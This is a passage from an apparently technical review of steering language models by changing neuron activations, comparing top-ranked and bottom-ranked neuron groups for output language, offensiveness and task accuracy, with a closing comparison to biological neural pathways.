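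The number of units needed depends on how much the model's behaviour has to change. In another experiment, Suau and colleagues used 1,037 sentence openings about people's occupations and clamped units for "woman" or "man" until GPT-2 Medium was equally likely to continue with "she" or "he". The median was about 15 units for "woman" and 4 for "man". The more an occupation's openings favoured one pronoun before clamping, the more units it took to balance them (correlations of −0.81 for "woman" and 0.65 for "man"). Of the 16 openings that needed more than 20 units for "man", 15 were about nurses. The toy example would predict this pattern if a stronger initial preference means a higher threshold.

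Models tolerate much larger changes when the target is a language. When Kojima and colleagues varied *k*, the target language generally appeared more often as *k* rose, up to a value between 1,000 and 10,000. Beyond that, the texts shared fewer word sequences with real texts in the language. Eventually the sentences became incoherent, and the program used to identify their language stopped recognising it. This pattern held in every model and language they tested. If *k* counts each end of the ranking separately, as it does elsewhere in their work, the range is 2,000 to 20,000 neurons, or about 1% to 9% of the smallest XGLM model. The usual 2,000 neurons are 0.09% of Llama 2 13B, so the same *k* changes a much smaller share of that model.

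Text generated for "bird" broke down when 200 units were set, whereas thousands could be set for a language. The models differ, but the replacement values probably matter too. Suau and colleagues pooled by maximum, so every token received a value that a unit normally reaches only on its strongest token, as if every word were about birds. Kojima and colleagues pooled by mean, so each token received a value typical of the language.

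The number of neurons that can be changed without damaging a model also depends on how much each one changes. In *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) tried to make models produce less offensive text. In MPT-7B, zeroing a small number of the top-ranked neurons helped a little, but zeroing more than about 2,000 damaged the model's predictions and began to make the text more offensive. Halving the neurons' values worked better and remained usable up to about 4,000 neurons. The best setting reduced the offensiveness score by a factor of 2.3 and raised perplexity by 0.92. Changing random neurons raised perplexity but left offensiveness almost the same, so the choice of neurons mattered.

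To avoid choosing how many neurons to change, they then multiplied each neuron's value by $2(1 - \text{AUROC})$ if its AUROC was above 0.5. A neuron with an AUROC of 0.6 keeps 80% of its value, and one with 0.9 keeps 20%. In Mistral 7B, this reduced offensiveness by a factor of 2.2. Zeroing reduced it by a factor of 3.7 with a smaller rise in perplexity, but achieved almost nothing in Falcon-40B, where the gradual method gave a factor of 1.6. Neither method changes neurons with an AUROC below 0.5, so these experiments don't show whether changing those neurons would have helped.

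### How far can a single neuron be pushed?

With thousands of neurons changing at once, it is hard to tell whether a text collapsed because the push was too strong or because some neurons pushed in the wrong direction. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, studied single neurons, adding $t$ copies of a neuron's output vector $v$ to the stream $r$. Later layers rescale the stream, so Liu measured the push by the angle between the changed stream and $v$. The two are usually almost perpendicular at the start, and so

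$$\cos\theta = \frac{g}{\sqrt{1+g^2}}, \qquad g = \frac{t\,|v|}{|r|}$$

where $g$ is the length of the added vector divided by the length of the stream.

Neuron 13312 in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B affects arithmetic. With small pushes, the model added the numbers in a sum as usual. From a cosine of about 0.3, where the added vector is about 31% as long as the stream, it multiplied them instead. The output began to break down at about 0.75, and Liu puts full collapse near 0.84, where the added vector is about 1.5 times as long as the stream. Over a wide range of strengths, the model consistently gave the product rather than other wrong answers.

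Neuron 347 in layer 25 of Qwen3-4B switches English output to Chinese. At cosines from 0.30 to 0.70, the switch came at the first generated token. Weaker interventions took longer, with the switch taking 96 tokens at 0.20 and not happening below about 0.18. A researcher who read only the first few words of each output would therefore miss some successful interventions. The arithmetic neuron never took effect before the eighth token, however strong the intervention.

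The direction of the push matters as much as its size, because a push in the wrong direction can wreck the text without ever producing the behaviour. Liu therefore measured the switching point and the collapse point for pushes in the same direction. As a control, Liu pushed ten random neurons from each of the two layers, matched so that the same dose changed the stream by the same amount. None of them switched the behaviour, and the models went on writing fluent English or adding correctly.

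The safe range also varies between models. Qwen and Llama models usually collapse when the added vector is about 1.4 to 1.7 times as long as the stream, but Gemma 3 collapses at about 0.3 times. Gemma 2 and 3 rescale a feed-forward layer's output before adding it to the stream, which limits how far a neuron can move the stream by changing its activation. The formula $(a' - a)\,w_{\text{out}}$ for the effect of overwriting a neuron therefore needs correcting in those models.

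Changing both groups can't be necessary for every behaviour, since one neuron could switch Qwen's output to Chinese. But Liu selected these neurons because they control a behaviour, and freely chose how far to push them instead of using their typical values. When 2,000 neurons are ranked by correlation and clamped to their medians, many may have weak effects or even effects in the wrong direction, and the total effect may be large enough only if the bottom group is changed too.

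## Changing one group or both: experiments on output language

The researcher can test most directly whether she needs her second list by changing the neurons on each list alone, then on both, and counting how often the model writes French. Kojima and colleagues did this for six languages in 2024, in what appears to be the first direct comparison. They used eight models, all now old. Three were XGLM models and three were BLOOM models, all trained on text in many languages. The other two were Llama 2 models, whose training text was about 90% English and 0.2% French.

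They gave the models no prompt, only the marker that begins a text, and let them write up to 64 tokens. They repeated this 100 times with different random seeds and classified the results with FastText, a program that identifies languages. A text counted as French if FastText gave French a score above 0.5. They compared the unchanged model with versions in which they clamped the top 1,000 neurons, the bottom 1,000, or all 2,000 to their medians for the target language. These are the percentages of texts in the target language, averaged over the six languages:

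| Model | Unchanged | Top 1,000 | Bottom 1,000 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM 564M | 9.3 | 80.3 | 38.5 | 88.3 |
| XGLM 1.7B | 9.2 | 59.3 | 14.7 | 69.0 |
| XGLM 2.9B | 8.5 | 67.0 | 11.0 | 71.5 |
| BLOOM 560M | 12.0 | 49.3 | 49.2 | 85.2 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 12.3 | 55.0 | 59.5 | 92.7 |
| BLOOM 3B | 12.2 | 54.3 | 57.8 | 86.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.5 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 35.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 12.2 | 19.7 | 16.2 | 22.0 |

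The results differ a lot between model families. In XGLM, changing the top neurons produces most of the effect, and changing the bottom ones as well raises the average by 4 to 10 points. In BLOOM, the two groups are about equally effective, and changing both works far better than changing either alone. The Llama 2 models rarely switch language, and their averages are inflated because they mostly write English anyway. Without English, the four averages are 0.8, 2.0, 6.8 and 25.0 for Llama 2 7B, and 1.8, 5.6, 3.2 and 7.6 for the 13B model.

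Changing both groups worked better than changing the better single group in 35 of the 48 combinations of model and language, equally well in 2 and worse in 11. For French, the benefit varied by model. In XGLM 2.9B, changing the top group produced French 60% of the time and changing both groups produced it 61% of the time, so including the bottom group added little. In BLOOM 3B, changing either group alone produced French 72% of the time, and changing both produced it 93% of the time. In Llama 2 7B, the rates were 1% for the top group, 8% for the bottom group and 7% for both.

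### Results for single languages

Some of the individual results are much more extreme than the averages:

| Model and language | Unchanged | Top 1,000 | Bottom 1,000 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 1.7B, Chinese | 6 | 1 | 89 | 90 |
| BLOOM 1.7B, German | 0 | 60 | 0 | 86 |
| Llama 2 7B, Chinese | 0 | 2 | 4 | 50 |
| XGLM 564M, Chinese | 7 | 82 | 50 | 79 |
| Llama 2 7B, French | 2 | 1 | 8 | 7 |

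The BLOOM result for Chinese is the best evidence that bottom-k neurons can control a behaviour. Changing the 1,000 neurons at the bottom of the ranking makes the model write Chinese nine times out of ten, but a researcher who kept only the top of the ranking would have concluded that neurons could not make it do so. The bottom group was more effective in more than one BLOOM model. In BLOOM 560M, the top group produced Chinese 24% of the time and the bottom group 61%, and in BLOOM 3B the figures were 24% and 91%.

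German in BLOOM 1.7B is odder. The bottom neurons produced no German texts on their own, but adding them to the top group raised the rate from 60% to 86%. If the researcher tested each group separately and dropped any that failed, she would drop this one by mistake. BLOOM 560M behaved in the same way, with 34% from the top group, 0% from the bottom group and 72% from both. (BLOOM's official training data contains neither German nor Japanese. Kojima and colleagues think that small amounts probably got in by accident.)

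Llama 2 7B switched to Chinese only when both groups were changed, just as the invented model with the higher threshold switched to French only when both of its neurons were changed. Spanish was similar, at 4%, 4% and 35%. But XGLM 564M wrote Chinese just as often when the bottom group was left unchanged.

### Do the effects add up?

If the two groups work independently, the simplest guess is that changing both raises the percentage by the sum of the two separate gains. For BLOOM 560M, the gains are 37.3 and 37.2 points, which predicts 86.5%, and the observed figure was 85.2%. The prediction is also close for the two larger XGLM models (64.8% predicted and 69.0% observed for one, 69.5% and 71.5% for the other) and for Llama 2 13B (23.7% predicted and 22.0% observed).

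The guess fails for XGLM 564M and BLOOM 1.7B, where it gives 109.5% and 102.2%. The observed percentage can't exceed 100, so a result below the guess doesn't show whether the groups overlap in what they do. For Llama 2 7B, the guess is too low, at 21.3% against an observed 35.7%. For Chinese alone, it gives 6% against an observed 50%.

That gap looks like evidence that the groups depend on each other, but percentages are probably the wrong thing to add. Clamping changes the model's scores, and the same push in score raises a rate of 50% much more than it raises a rate of 1%. It makes more sense to work with odds, where a rate of 80% corresponds to odds of 4. If each group multiplies the odds of French by a fixed factor, then

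$$o_{\text{both}} = \frac{o_{\text{top}} \times o_{\text{bottom}}}{o_{\text{unchanged}}}, \qquad o = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

BLOOM 560M wrote French 13% of the time when unchanged, 37% when only the top group of neurons was changed, and 85% when only the bottom group was changed. These rates correspond to odds of 0.149, 0.587 and 5.67. If each change multiplies the odds by the same factor whether or not the other is made, changing both groups should give odds of about 22, or a rate of 96%. The observed rate was 93%.

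For Chinese in Llama 2 7B, the prediction depends on how often the unchanged model writes Chinese, and 100 texts, none of them in Chinese, are too few to estimate that well. The formula predicts 46%, close to the observed 50%, if the true rate is 0.1%, but only about 15% if it is 0.5%. The jump from 2% and 4% to 50% could therefore come from two independent effects or from groups whose effects depend on each other.

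Many of the smaller differences are also within sampling error. A model with a true rate of 80% will score between about 72% and 88% in most runs of 100 texts. Sampling error could easily produce the difference between 82% and 79% for Chinese in XGLM 564M, or between 8% and 7% for French in Llama 2 7B. Kojima and colleagues used the same random seeds in each condition, which may reduce the error a little. Sampling error can't explain the large differences in BLOOM.

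### Twice as many neurons

The main objection to this comparison is that the "both" condition changes 2,000 neurons, while the "top" condition changes only 1,000. Perhaps BLOOM would have done equally well with the top 2,000 neurons in the ranking. If so, changing more neurons would be enough, and it wouldn't matter whether the extra ones rise or fall with French. The comparison can't rule this out because it didn't include the top 2,000.

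Kojima and colleagues varied the number of neurons, but they changed the two groups together. The totals run from 2 to 200,000, increasing tenfold each time, and the sample texts for 2,000 are identical to those for the top and bottom 1,000. With 20 neurons, most of the German samples from XGLM 564M were still in other languages. With 200 they were all in German, and with 20,000 they were strings such as "die ein ein siege einmal". So 100 neurons from each end can be enough to produce German in this model. But the objection doesn't matter for XGLM, because the top 1,000 alone already gave 89%.

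The comparison between the top and bottom groups is fair because each has 1,000 neurons. The top group did better in 28 of the 48 combinations, the bottom group did better in 18, and they tied in 2. In BLOOM, the bottom group did better for Chinese in all three model sizes. A researcher who can change only 1,000 neurons would therefore sometimes do better to choose them all from the bottom. Changing more top neurons seems unlikely to help with Chinese in BLOOM 1.7B, where changing the first 1,000 reduced the rate from 6% to 1%, although nobody seems to have tried it. The tests that hold the total number of neurons fixed come from other tasks.

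*Language Arithmetics* offers a partial answer for a different pair of groups. Its experiments put six simple questions, such as "Where are you from?", to Llama 3.1 8B in each of 21 languages and tried to make the model answer in another language. They used LAPE, which finds neurons that are positive mainly in one or two languages. One version of the intervention added to each target-language neuron its average value for that language. Another also switched off the neurons of the language of the question, by setting them to zero or a slightly negative number. The rows are the share of neurons with the lowest LAPE from which the selection came, and the figures are success rates in per cent:

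| Share | Target neurons only | Target and source neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30.5 | 42.3 |
| 2% | 36.6 | 48.0 |
| 5% | 43.3 | 55.4 |

The second column again involves more neurons, but comparing results at 2% and 5% can allow for that. At 2%, a language has about 990 neurons on average, so changing the neurons of two languages alters about 2,000. At 5%, a single language has about 2,600. Changing both languages' neurons at 2% succeeded 48.0% of the time, while changing only the wanted language's neurons at 5% succeeded 43.3% of the time, although it altered more neurons. Replacing values instead of adding to them gave the same pattern, with 38.9% and 32.8%. Lowering the unwanted language's neurons therefore helped in a way that raising more of the wanted language's neurons did not.

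However, these source-language neurons are not the same as bottom-k neurons, since a neuron that is low on every language except German does not reach the bottom of the French ranking. The two kinds also seem to act differently. The bottom-k neurons for Chinese in BLOOM selected one particular output language, whereas switching off only the English neurons made the model answer English questions in Spanish, French or Russian in a few cases.

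### Success with the top group alone

Sundar, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *Steering into New Embedding Spaces*, give the strongest evidence that the second list is often unnecessary. They steered three multilingual models, Aya-8B, PolyLM-13B and Bloom-7B, towards English, German, French, Spanish and Japanese. They ranked neurons by AUROC, took only the *k* highest, and set each to its mean activation on text in the target language. They varied *k* from 100 to 5,000 and had the models write 2,048 unprompted sentences at each setting.

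The target language became more probable in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and language. The later analyses used values of *k* that produced the target language without raising perplexity too much: 2,000 for Aya-8B and PolyLM-13B, and 100 for Bloom-7B. The small value for Bloom-7B is striking because the model produced German and Japanese with high probability, although its official training data contains neither. The smaller BLOOM models in the earlier comparison produced German in 34% to 60% of texts with 1,000 top neurons.

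The exception was English in Aya-8B, which became less likely. Sundar and colleagues suggest that English is this model's default and that any such intervention pushes the model away from it. Changing the top group also lowered the rate of English in XGLM 1.7B, from 36% to 23%, while changing the bottom group raised it to 43%. Sundar and colleagues did not try changing the bottom group, so we don't know whether that would have raised the rate of English in Aya-8B.

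Their results refute the claim that a researcher must always change both groups to choose a language. In two of the models they changed 2,000 top neurons, the condition missing from the earlier comparison. But they didn't test the cases where that comparison most favoured including the bottom group. Chinese, which the top neurons could not reliably produce in BLOOM, was one of the "other" languages here and never a target. They left out Llama models because they wanted models with well-documented training languages. They also had no run that included the bottom neurons, so we don't know whether a mixed group would have produced the target language more often or with less damage to the text.

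The methods also differ in several ways, any of which might explain why the top group did well. AUROC and AP can select different neurons. The three models are larger than the XGLM and BLOOM models in the earlier comparison, and Aya-8B and PolyLM-13B had further training to follow instructions or to chat.

Rahmanisa and colleagues shifted probabilities using LAPE neurons, which also suggests that changing only the rising neurons is often enough. However, a shift in probability doesn't always change the output language.

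### When there is a prompt

A model that writes without a prompt has no reason to prefer French. To see what happens when it does have one, Kojima and colleagues told the models to translate English sentences "into a target language" without naming the language, and clamped both groups for the language they wanted. They measured how often the output was in that language and also its BLEU score, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. For 100 sentences from the FLORES-200 collection, Llama 2 7B gave these results:

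| Language | In the target language (%) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| German | 0 → 66 | 2.6 → 17.7 |
| Spanish | 4 → 77 | 3.3 → 16.6 |
| Japanese | 0 → 58 | 0.3 → 10.4 |
| French | 1 → 58 | 4.1 → 21.5 |
| Chinese | 1 → 76 | 1.0 → 11.5 |

The same clamping had produced French in only 7% of unprompted texts, probably because a request to translate already makes languages other than English more likely, so a weaker intervention is enough to select one. The researcher should therefore test the neurons on the kind of prompt she plans to use.

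The other model families switched language without translating. BLOOM 1.7B went from 0% to 56% German, but its BLEU score stayed at 1.3. Its outputs were usually unrelated to the source sentence or repeated the English. XGLM 564M reached 38% German with a BLEU score of 0, often by writing the word "Deutsch", which fastText would classify as German.

Clamping the neurons had much less effect when the prompt named a language. When the prompt asked for German, clamping the French neurons produced French only 3% of the time, and clamping the Japanese neurons never produced Japanese. The one exception was that clamping the Chinese neurons made Llama 2 7B write Chinese 96% of the time when the prompt asked for Japanese. Kojima and colleagues suggest that Chinese and Japanese share some neurons in this model, as the two languages share many characters.

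Clamping the neurons for the language already requested in the prompt made the translations worse. German output rose from 96% to 99%, but BLEU fell from 32.8 to 24.4. For Japanese, BLEU fell from 24.3 to 19.7. All the translation tests changed both groups, so they don't show which group's change lowered the scores.

People usually name the language they want or make it obvious, but some models still answer in the wrong one. Xie, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?*, tested whether clamping the top and bottom 1,000 neurons could fix this. They used four models trained to follow instructions (two Llama 2 models, Llama 3 8B and BLOOMZ), six languages, and two tasks, answering questions and summarising news. They report an average reduction in wrong-language answers of 0.83%, but the 48 results in their main table average a reduction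 of about 2.5 percentage points. That is still small, and more than two thirds of it comes from BLOOMZ in Japanese, where wrong-language answers fell from 72% to 25% on questions and from 85% to 46% on summaries. In some other cases wrong-language answers increased. For example, BLOOMZ's wrong-language summaries rose from 13% to 34% in Indonesian.

The average effect of an intervention can be small even when it changes many answers. When Llama 2 7B answered questions in Japanese, the intervention corrected the language of 20% of the answers and changed 16% to a wrong language. Xie and colleagues also examined the 20 most probable tokens at each step. The intervention usually made tokens of the target language more probable, but often not enough to make one of them the most probable. Because the experiments always used the most probable token, moving a target-language token from fifth place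 to second had no effect on the output.

The threshold example would predict this result for a push that is too weak, but here the push already included both groups. Varying the number of neurons from 50 to 1,000 per group showed no consistent trend on the summaries. In Japanese, more neurons helped BLOOMZ up to about 500 per group, while Llama 2 13B gave slightly more wrong-language answers as the number rose. Including the bottom group therefore does not guarantee control in a model that has learned to follow instructions.

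### Writing in a language and being good at it

FastText measures whether a text looks German, not whether it makes sense. BLOOM 1.7B scored 86% for German with both groups clamped, but one of its sample texts contains the gibberish phrase "und so controllerein und unsere am und unsere lange". One of XGLM 564M's Spanish samples is a repetitive list of South American countries. If the researcher wants good French, she needs to know whether the neurons that select a language also improve the model's competence in it.

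Mondal and colleagues found little sign of this when they changed the test language's neurons in models trained on English tasks. On XNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, setting Llama 3.1 8B's LAPE neurons to their means changed accuracy from 80.5% to 79.5% in Vietnamese, from 75.0% to 75.2% in Hindi and from 70.0% to 70.4% in Urdu. On questions about Chinese passages, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 56% to 10%, but rose to 61% with neurons chosen by a different method. No method helped consistently. Retraining only the language-specific neurons didn't help either, and retraining random neurons gave similar results.

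Mondal and colleagues suspect that these neurons also carry information the model needs for the task, and that overwriting them destroys that information. Xie and colleagues, who changed neurons from both ends of the ranking, came to a similar view because the intervention often changed an answer's content as well as its language. The overlap between answers and reference answers hardly improved on average.

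Rahmanisa and colleagues measured both control and competence. Raising a language's neurons nearly always shifted probability towards that language, but doing so during tests of knowledge and common sense in the same language changed average accuracy by between −0.8 and +1.3 percentage points, depending on the model and the test. Raising another language's neurons usually reduced accuracy, by up to 7.2 points on average.

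*Language Arithmetics* reports more positive results than Mondal and colleagues, with improvements of up to 10–20% for some pairs of languages and little change for most others. The most consistent benefits were in translation and question answering. The paper attributes the difference partly to adding to the neurons' values instead of replacing them, which preserves more of the information they carry about the text. This is plausible, but the experiments also used more languages and did not first train the models on English examples, so we can't be sure that adding made the difference.

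Clamping helped a great deal on one task. Sundar and colleagues averaged a model's last-layer vectors over each sentence and used the averages to find the sentence's translation among about 1,000 candidates. Clamping the top neurons for the query's language raised accuracy by a median of 32% in Aya-8B, 14% in Bloom-7B and 0.5% in PolyLM-13B. Clamping random neurons instead made Aya-8B and PolyLM-13B worse at the task. The clamped neurons have the same values whatever language a sentence is in, so part of the gain may come from removing differences between languages that interfere with matching meanings. That would make translations easier to find without making the model better at writing in a given language.

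## Neurons that help and neurons that hinder a task

In most of the language experiments, changing both groups meant changing twice as many neurons. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by changing 100 neurons in every condition. Their two groups are *supportive* neurons, which make the right answer more likely, and *inhibitory* neurons, which make it less likely.

### Scoring neurons by their effect

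Their method, NeuronLLM, applies integrated gradients to multiple-choice questions with four options. Let $P$ be the probability of the right option's letter divided by the total probability of all four letters. If a neuron's activation on a question is $a$, its score is

$$a \times \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} P'\!\left(\frac{k}{16}\,a\right) \approx P(a) - P(0)$$

where $P'$ is the slope of $P$ as the neuron's activation changes. A neuron with a score of +0.05 therefore adds about 5 percentage points to $P$, and one with a score of −0.05 takes about 5 away. Like other products of activation and gradient, the score doesn't depend on the sign convention of a gated neuron.

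Dividing by the four letters' total prevents a neuron from scoring well just because it makes the model more inclined to answer with a letter. Suppose the right letter has a probability of 0.2 and the three wrong ones 0.1 each, with the rest going to other words. Such a neuron might raise these to 0.3 and 0.15. $P$ would still be 0.4, so NeuronLLM would give the neuron a score of zero. Li and colleagues compared their score with one based on the right letter's probability among all words. On 300 questions, strengthening the neurons that scored highest on this alternative raised the right option's probability by 139% on average, but it also raised the wrong options' by 106%. Strengthening NeuronLLM's supportive neurons raised the right option's probability by 155% and lowered the wrong options' by 23%.

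A neuron could also score highly by luck, for instance by pushing the model towards the letter B on a question whose answer happens to be B. Li and colleagues therefore wrote three versions of every question, with the options in different orders, and added up the neuron's scores. The score of a neuron like this rises when B is right and falls when B is wrong, so much of it cancels out.

They used only five questions per task to choose neurons. For each question, they listed the 5,000 neurons with the highest scores and the 5,000 with the lowest. They discarded any neuron that was among the highest for one question and among the lowest for another. They then added up each remaining neuron's scores and kept the 100 neurons with the highest totals and the 100 with the lowest.

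### Supportive neurons and rising neurons

These two groups are not the top-k and bottom-k neurons of an AP ranking. In the table, the five invented neurons start at their average activations on French text, and the researcher wants to make French still more likely. She doubles the activations of supportive neurons and sets those of inhibitory neurons to zero, as in NeuronLLM.

| Neuron | Group by AP | Activation × effect | Role | Operation | Change in French score |
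|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | top | +0.60 | supportive | double | +0.60 |
| B | top | −0.04 | inhibitory | zero | +0.04 |
| C | bottom | +0.45 | supportive | double | +0.45 |
| D | top | −0.30 | inhibitory | zero | +0.30 |
| E | bottom | 0 | neither | none | 0 |

Every change now helps, whereas clamping neuron D to its French average lowered the score. But the supportive group alone contains both a rising neuron (A) and a falling one (C). So an experiment proving that a researcher must change both supportive and inhibitory neurons would not prove that she must change both rising and falling ones.

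### Results with 100 neurons

Li and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Baichuan 2 7B on four tasks: identifying what kind of thing a name refers to, dividing sentences into phrases, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, and answering common-sense questions. Each task had 100 test questions, or 300 with the shuffled versions. Llama 2 7B could already answer only half of the 100, so its accuracy could rise or fall.

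To improve performance, they used the same operations as in the French example. To degrade it, they zeroed supportive neurons and doubled inhibitory ones. They measured the relative change in accuracy, so a fall from 60% to 45% counts as a 25% fall. The table shows averages over the four tasks. The fourth column, calculated from their results for single tasks, uses the result from whichever group of neurons worked better on each task.

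| Aim and model | Supportive only | Inhibitory only | Better group for each task | "Both" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degrade, Llama 2 7B | 42.1 | 44.6 | 45.2 | 51.4 |
| Degrade, Baichuan 2 7B | 46.0 | 28.9 | 46.0 | 54.2 |
| Degrade, Llama 2 13B | 22.8 | 26.0 | 27.5 | 33.0 |
| Improve, Llama 2 7B | 14.3 | 10.8 | 15.8 | 16.7 |
| Improve, Baichuan 2 7B | 19.3 | 19.3 | 21.5 | 22.8 |
| Improve, Llama 2 13B | 7.9 | 3.7 | 9.1 | 9.2 |

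Changing 100 random neurons had almost no effect, so the scores identify neurons that matter. The inhibitory group is clearly useful too, since changing it alone had about as much effect as changing the supportive group alone in several rows of the table, and more when the aim was to degrade the Llama models.

"Both" has the largest average in every row, and this can't be because more neurons were changed, since the total is always 100. However, Li and colleagues tried every proportion of supportive neurons from 0% to 100% in steps of 10% and reported the best result. That range appears to include the two single-group conditions, and if it does, "both" could hardly do worse than either.

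Their detailed results support this reading. In 8 of the 24 combinations of model, task and aim, the figures for "both" are identical to those for a single group, the supportive group in five cases and the inhibitory group in three. In two other combinations, "both" changed accuracy slightly less than a single group did, but did better on a second measure, the share of questions that the model got right in at least two of the three versions. If Li and colleagues picked the mixture with the highest sum of the two measures, that would explain all 24 results.

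They give no results for individual mixtures and describe no separate questions for choosing among them, so they seem to have chosen the mixture using the test questions. This would inflate the result even if all mixtures were equally good, because the best of eleven independent measurements is, on average, about 1.6 standard deviations above their mean. The inflation here is probably smaller, because neighbouring mixtures share most of their neurons.

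When the aim is to improve performance, changing both groups beats changing the better group for each task by 0.9, 1.3 and 0.1 in the three models. That is at most about two or three extra right answers in 300, a gain that choosing the best mixture could easily produce. When the aim is to degrade performance, the advantage is 5.5 to 8.2, or roughly 10 to 15 answers in 300. Some individual results are too large to be explained by choosing the best of eleven. On the task about names, Baichuan's accuracy fell from 70% to about 46% with the supportive group, 53% with the inhibitory group and 25% with a mixture. So mixing the groups probably helped to degrade performance on some tasks, but there is little evidence that it helped to improve performance.

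If the number of neurons to change is fixed, a mixture might work better than one kind alone. Taking half of each list selects the 50 strongest neurons of each kind, and the strongest inhibitory neuron may well matter more than the hundredth supportive one. A natural approach would be to rank all neurons by the absolute size of their scores and change the first 100. The scores would then determine the mixture, without any need to look at the test questions.

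### What the degraded models had lost

With four options, guessing gives 25%. After the strongest degrading intervention, Llama 2 7B scored about 28% on three of the tasks and 19% on sentiment, and Baichuan scored between 25% and 29% on all four. Once scores were close to guessing, adding more neurons changed little. On common-sense questions, Llama 2 7B's relative loss was 17% with a budget of 10 neurons, 43% with 50, 50% with 100 and 53% with 500.

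A model that answered "A" to everything would also score about 25% if the right answers were evenly spread. The interventions may therefore have damaged the models' ability to answer multiple-choice questions at all, rather than their ability to recognise names or judge reviews. Results for neurons shared between tasks suggest that this is part of the explanation. When Li and colleagues changed 100 neurons selected for more than one task, Baichuan's accuracy fell by 53.0% on average, almost as much as the 54.2% fall when they chose neurons for each task. In Llama 2 13B, changing the shared neurons reduced accuracy by only 14.5%, compared with 33.0% for neurons chosen for each task. When they excluded the shared neurons, the remaining ones mainly affected the task they had been selected for.

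### Using both groups with other scores

Earlier methods for finding task neurons kept only those with the highest scores. Li and colleagues tried adding the lowest-scoring neurons to two of these methods, with the same total of 100. One method scores neurons by the difference between the right option's probability and the average of the wrong ones. It gave these relative changes in accuracy:

| Aim and model | Supportive only | Inhibitory only | "Both" |
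|---|---|---|---|
| Degrade, Llama 2 7B | 34.6 | 29.3 | 39.7 |
| Degrade, Baichuan 2 7B | 16.3 | 17.7 | 33.4 |
| Degrade, Llama 2 13B | 4.6 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| Improve, Llama 2 7B | 8.9 | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| Improve, Baichuan 2 7B | 8.5 | 18.5 | 19.0 |
| Improve, Llama 2 13B | 6.6 | 5.5 | 7.9 |

The method does better in every row than its original form, which used only supportive neurons. But in two of the rows with the largest gains, most of the improvement comes from the inhibitory group alone. For degrading Llama 2 13B, that group raised the figure from 4.6 to 13.1, and the mixture added only another 2.1. For improving Baichuan, the inhibitory group gave 18.5 and the mixture 19.0. These cases show that ignoring inhibitory neurons can be a mistake, but they don't show that a researcher needs both groups.

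When degrading Baichuan, however, the mixture did about as much as the two groups' separate effects added together, even though it contained only 100 neurons. The second method, which uses the right option's probability among all words, gave similar results, with 18.7 for the supportive group, 23.8 for the inhibitory group and 34.3 for the mixture. The objection about choosing the best mixture applies to these results too, but it is hard to see how it could explain a gap this large.

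### Neurons that help one task and hinder another

"Supportive" and "inhibitory" describe a neuron's effect on a particular task. In Llama 2 7B, Li and colleagues strengthened common-sense answering by doubling 100 supportive neurons and zeroing 400 inhibitory ones. Accuracy rose by 10.7% on common-sense questions but fell by 18.3% on sentiment. They then did the same for sentiment, using 720 supportive and 480 inhibitory neurons. Accuracy rose by 10.7% on sentiment but fell by 11.8% on common-sense questions.

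Li and colleagues conclude that the same neurons can help with one task and hinder another. That is plausible, but they changed 500 or 1,200 neurons at once, which might harm performance on other tasks whichever neurons they chose. They do not compare this with changing equally many random neurons. The result is still a reason for caution about permanently zeroing a model's inhibitory neurons, since they may be inhibitory only on the task used to find them.

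Strengthening the neurons for one task sometimes had the useful side effect of improving another. Li and colleagues suggest that a threshold explains this. An ability may be too weak to help with the second task until the intervention strengthens it. Weakening the same neurons would then not harm the second task, because the ability was not contributing to it.

### The comparison with brains

Li and colleagues took the idea of opposing groups from biology, and they liken supportive and inhibitory neurons to the excitatory and inhibitory units of a nervous system. The comparison is misleading if it suggests that a language model has two kinds of neuron. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* that, under Dale's principle, a biological neuron either excites all the neurons it connects to or inhibits all of them.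 Units in artificial networks normally have outgoing weights of both signs, and ordinary training can flip those signs, so Wang, Yang and colleagues had to build the restriction into their network's design.

A neuron in a language model can both excite and inhibit, unlike a biological neuron under Dale's principle. Its output vector can raise the scores of some words and lower those of others, and in a gated layer the neuron can also subtract the vector instead of adding it. *Collective Dynamics in Spiking Neural Networks Beyond Dale's Principle* (Ah-Weng and Rajpal, 2026) describes the principle as a rule of thumb and cites recent experiments that point to biological neurons that can do both.

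NeuronLLM is modelled specifically on the basal ganglia, a group of regions deep in the brain that help to control movement. In the classic account, a "direct" pathway promotes movement and an "indirect" pathway suppresses it. This is a better analogy because the opposition is between pathways, not types of cell. *Surprises From the Basal Ganglia* (Graybiel, 2025) explains that both pathways start with neurons that inhibit their targets. In the direct pathway, these neurons inhibit a region that would otherwise inhibit the thalamus, which promotes movement. Two inhibitory steps in a row amount to excitation. The indirect pathway has three inhibitory steps and one excitatory step, so it inhibits movement overall. Neuron C resembles the direct pathway because its activation and its effect per unit are both negative, so it contributes to French.

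However, the classic account is being revised. Graybiel describes evidence from mice that the two pathways can be active at the same time, as if cooperating, and that learning can change or even reverse their functions. Researchers have also found a second pair of pathways with the opposite effects on movement.

An experiment with mice gives a reason for caution about inhibitory groups. Li and Jin (2023), in *Multiple dynamic interactions from basal ganglia direct and indirect pathways*, trained mice to press one lever after a wait of 2 seconds and another after 8 seconds. When they used light to inhibit the indirect pathway temporarily, the mice chose better, as we'd expect if the pathway only hindered the task. But when they destroyed neurons in the pathway, the mice chose worse. Li and Jin propose that the pathway contains two interacting circuits with opposite effects, and that its influence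 depends on how active it is. By analogy, a model might improve when a group of neurons is weakened but get worse when the group is removed. NeuronLLM always zeroes inhibitory neurons when it aims to improve a task, so its results can't show whether this happens.

Scores of both signs can also arise without opposing pathways. If a model has any room to improve on a question, some small changes will help and others will hurt, so even a network with random weights would have neurons with positive and negative scores.

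### Changing every neuron by a different amount

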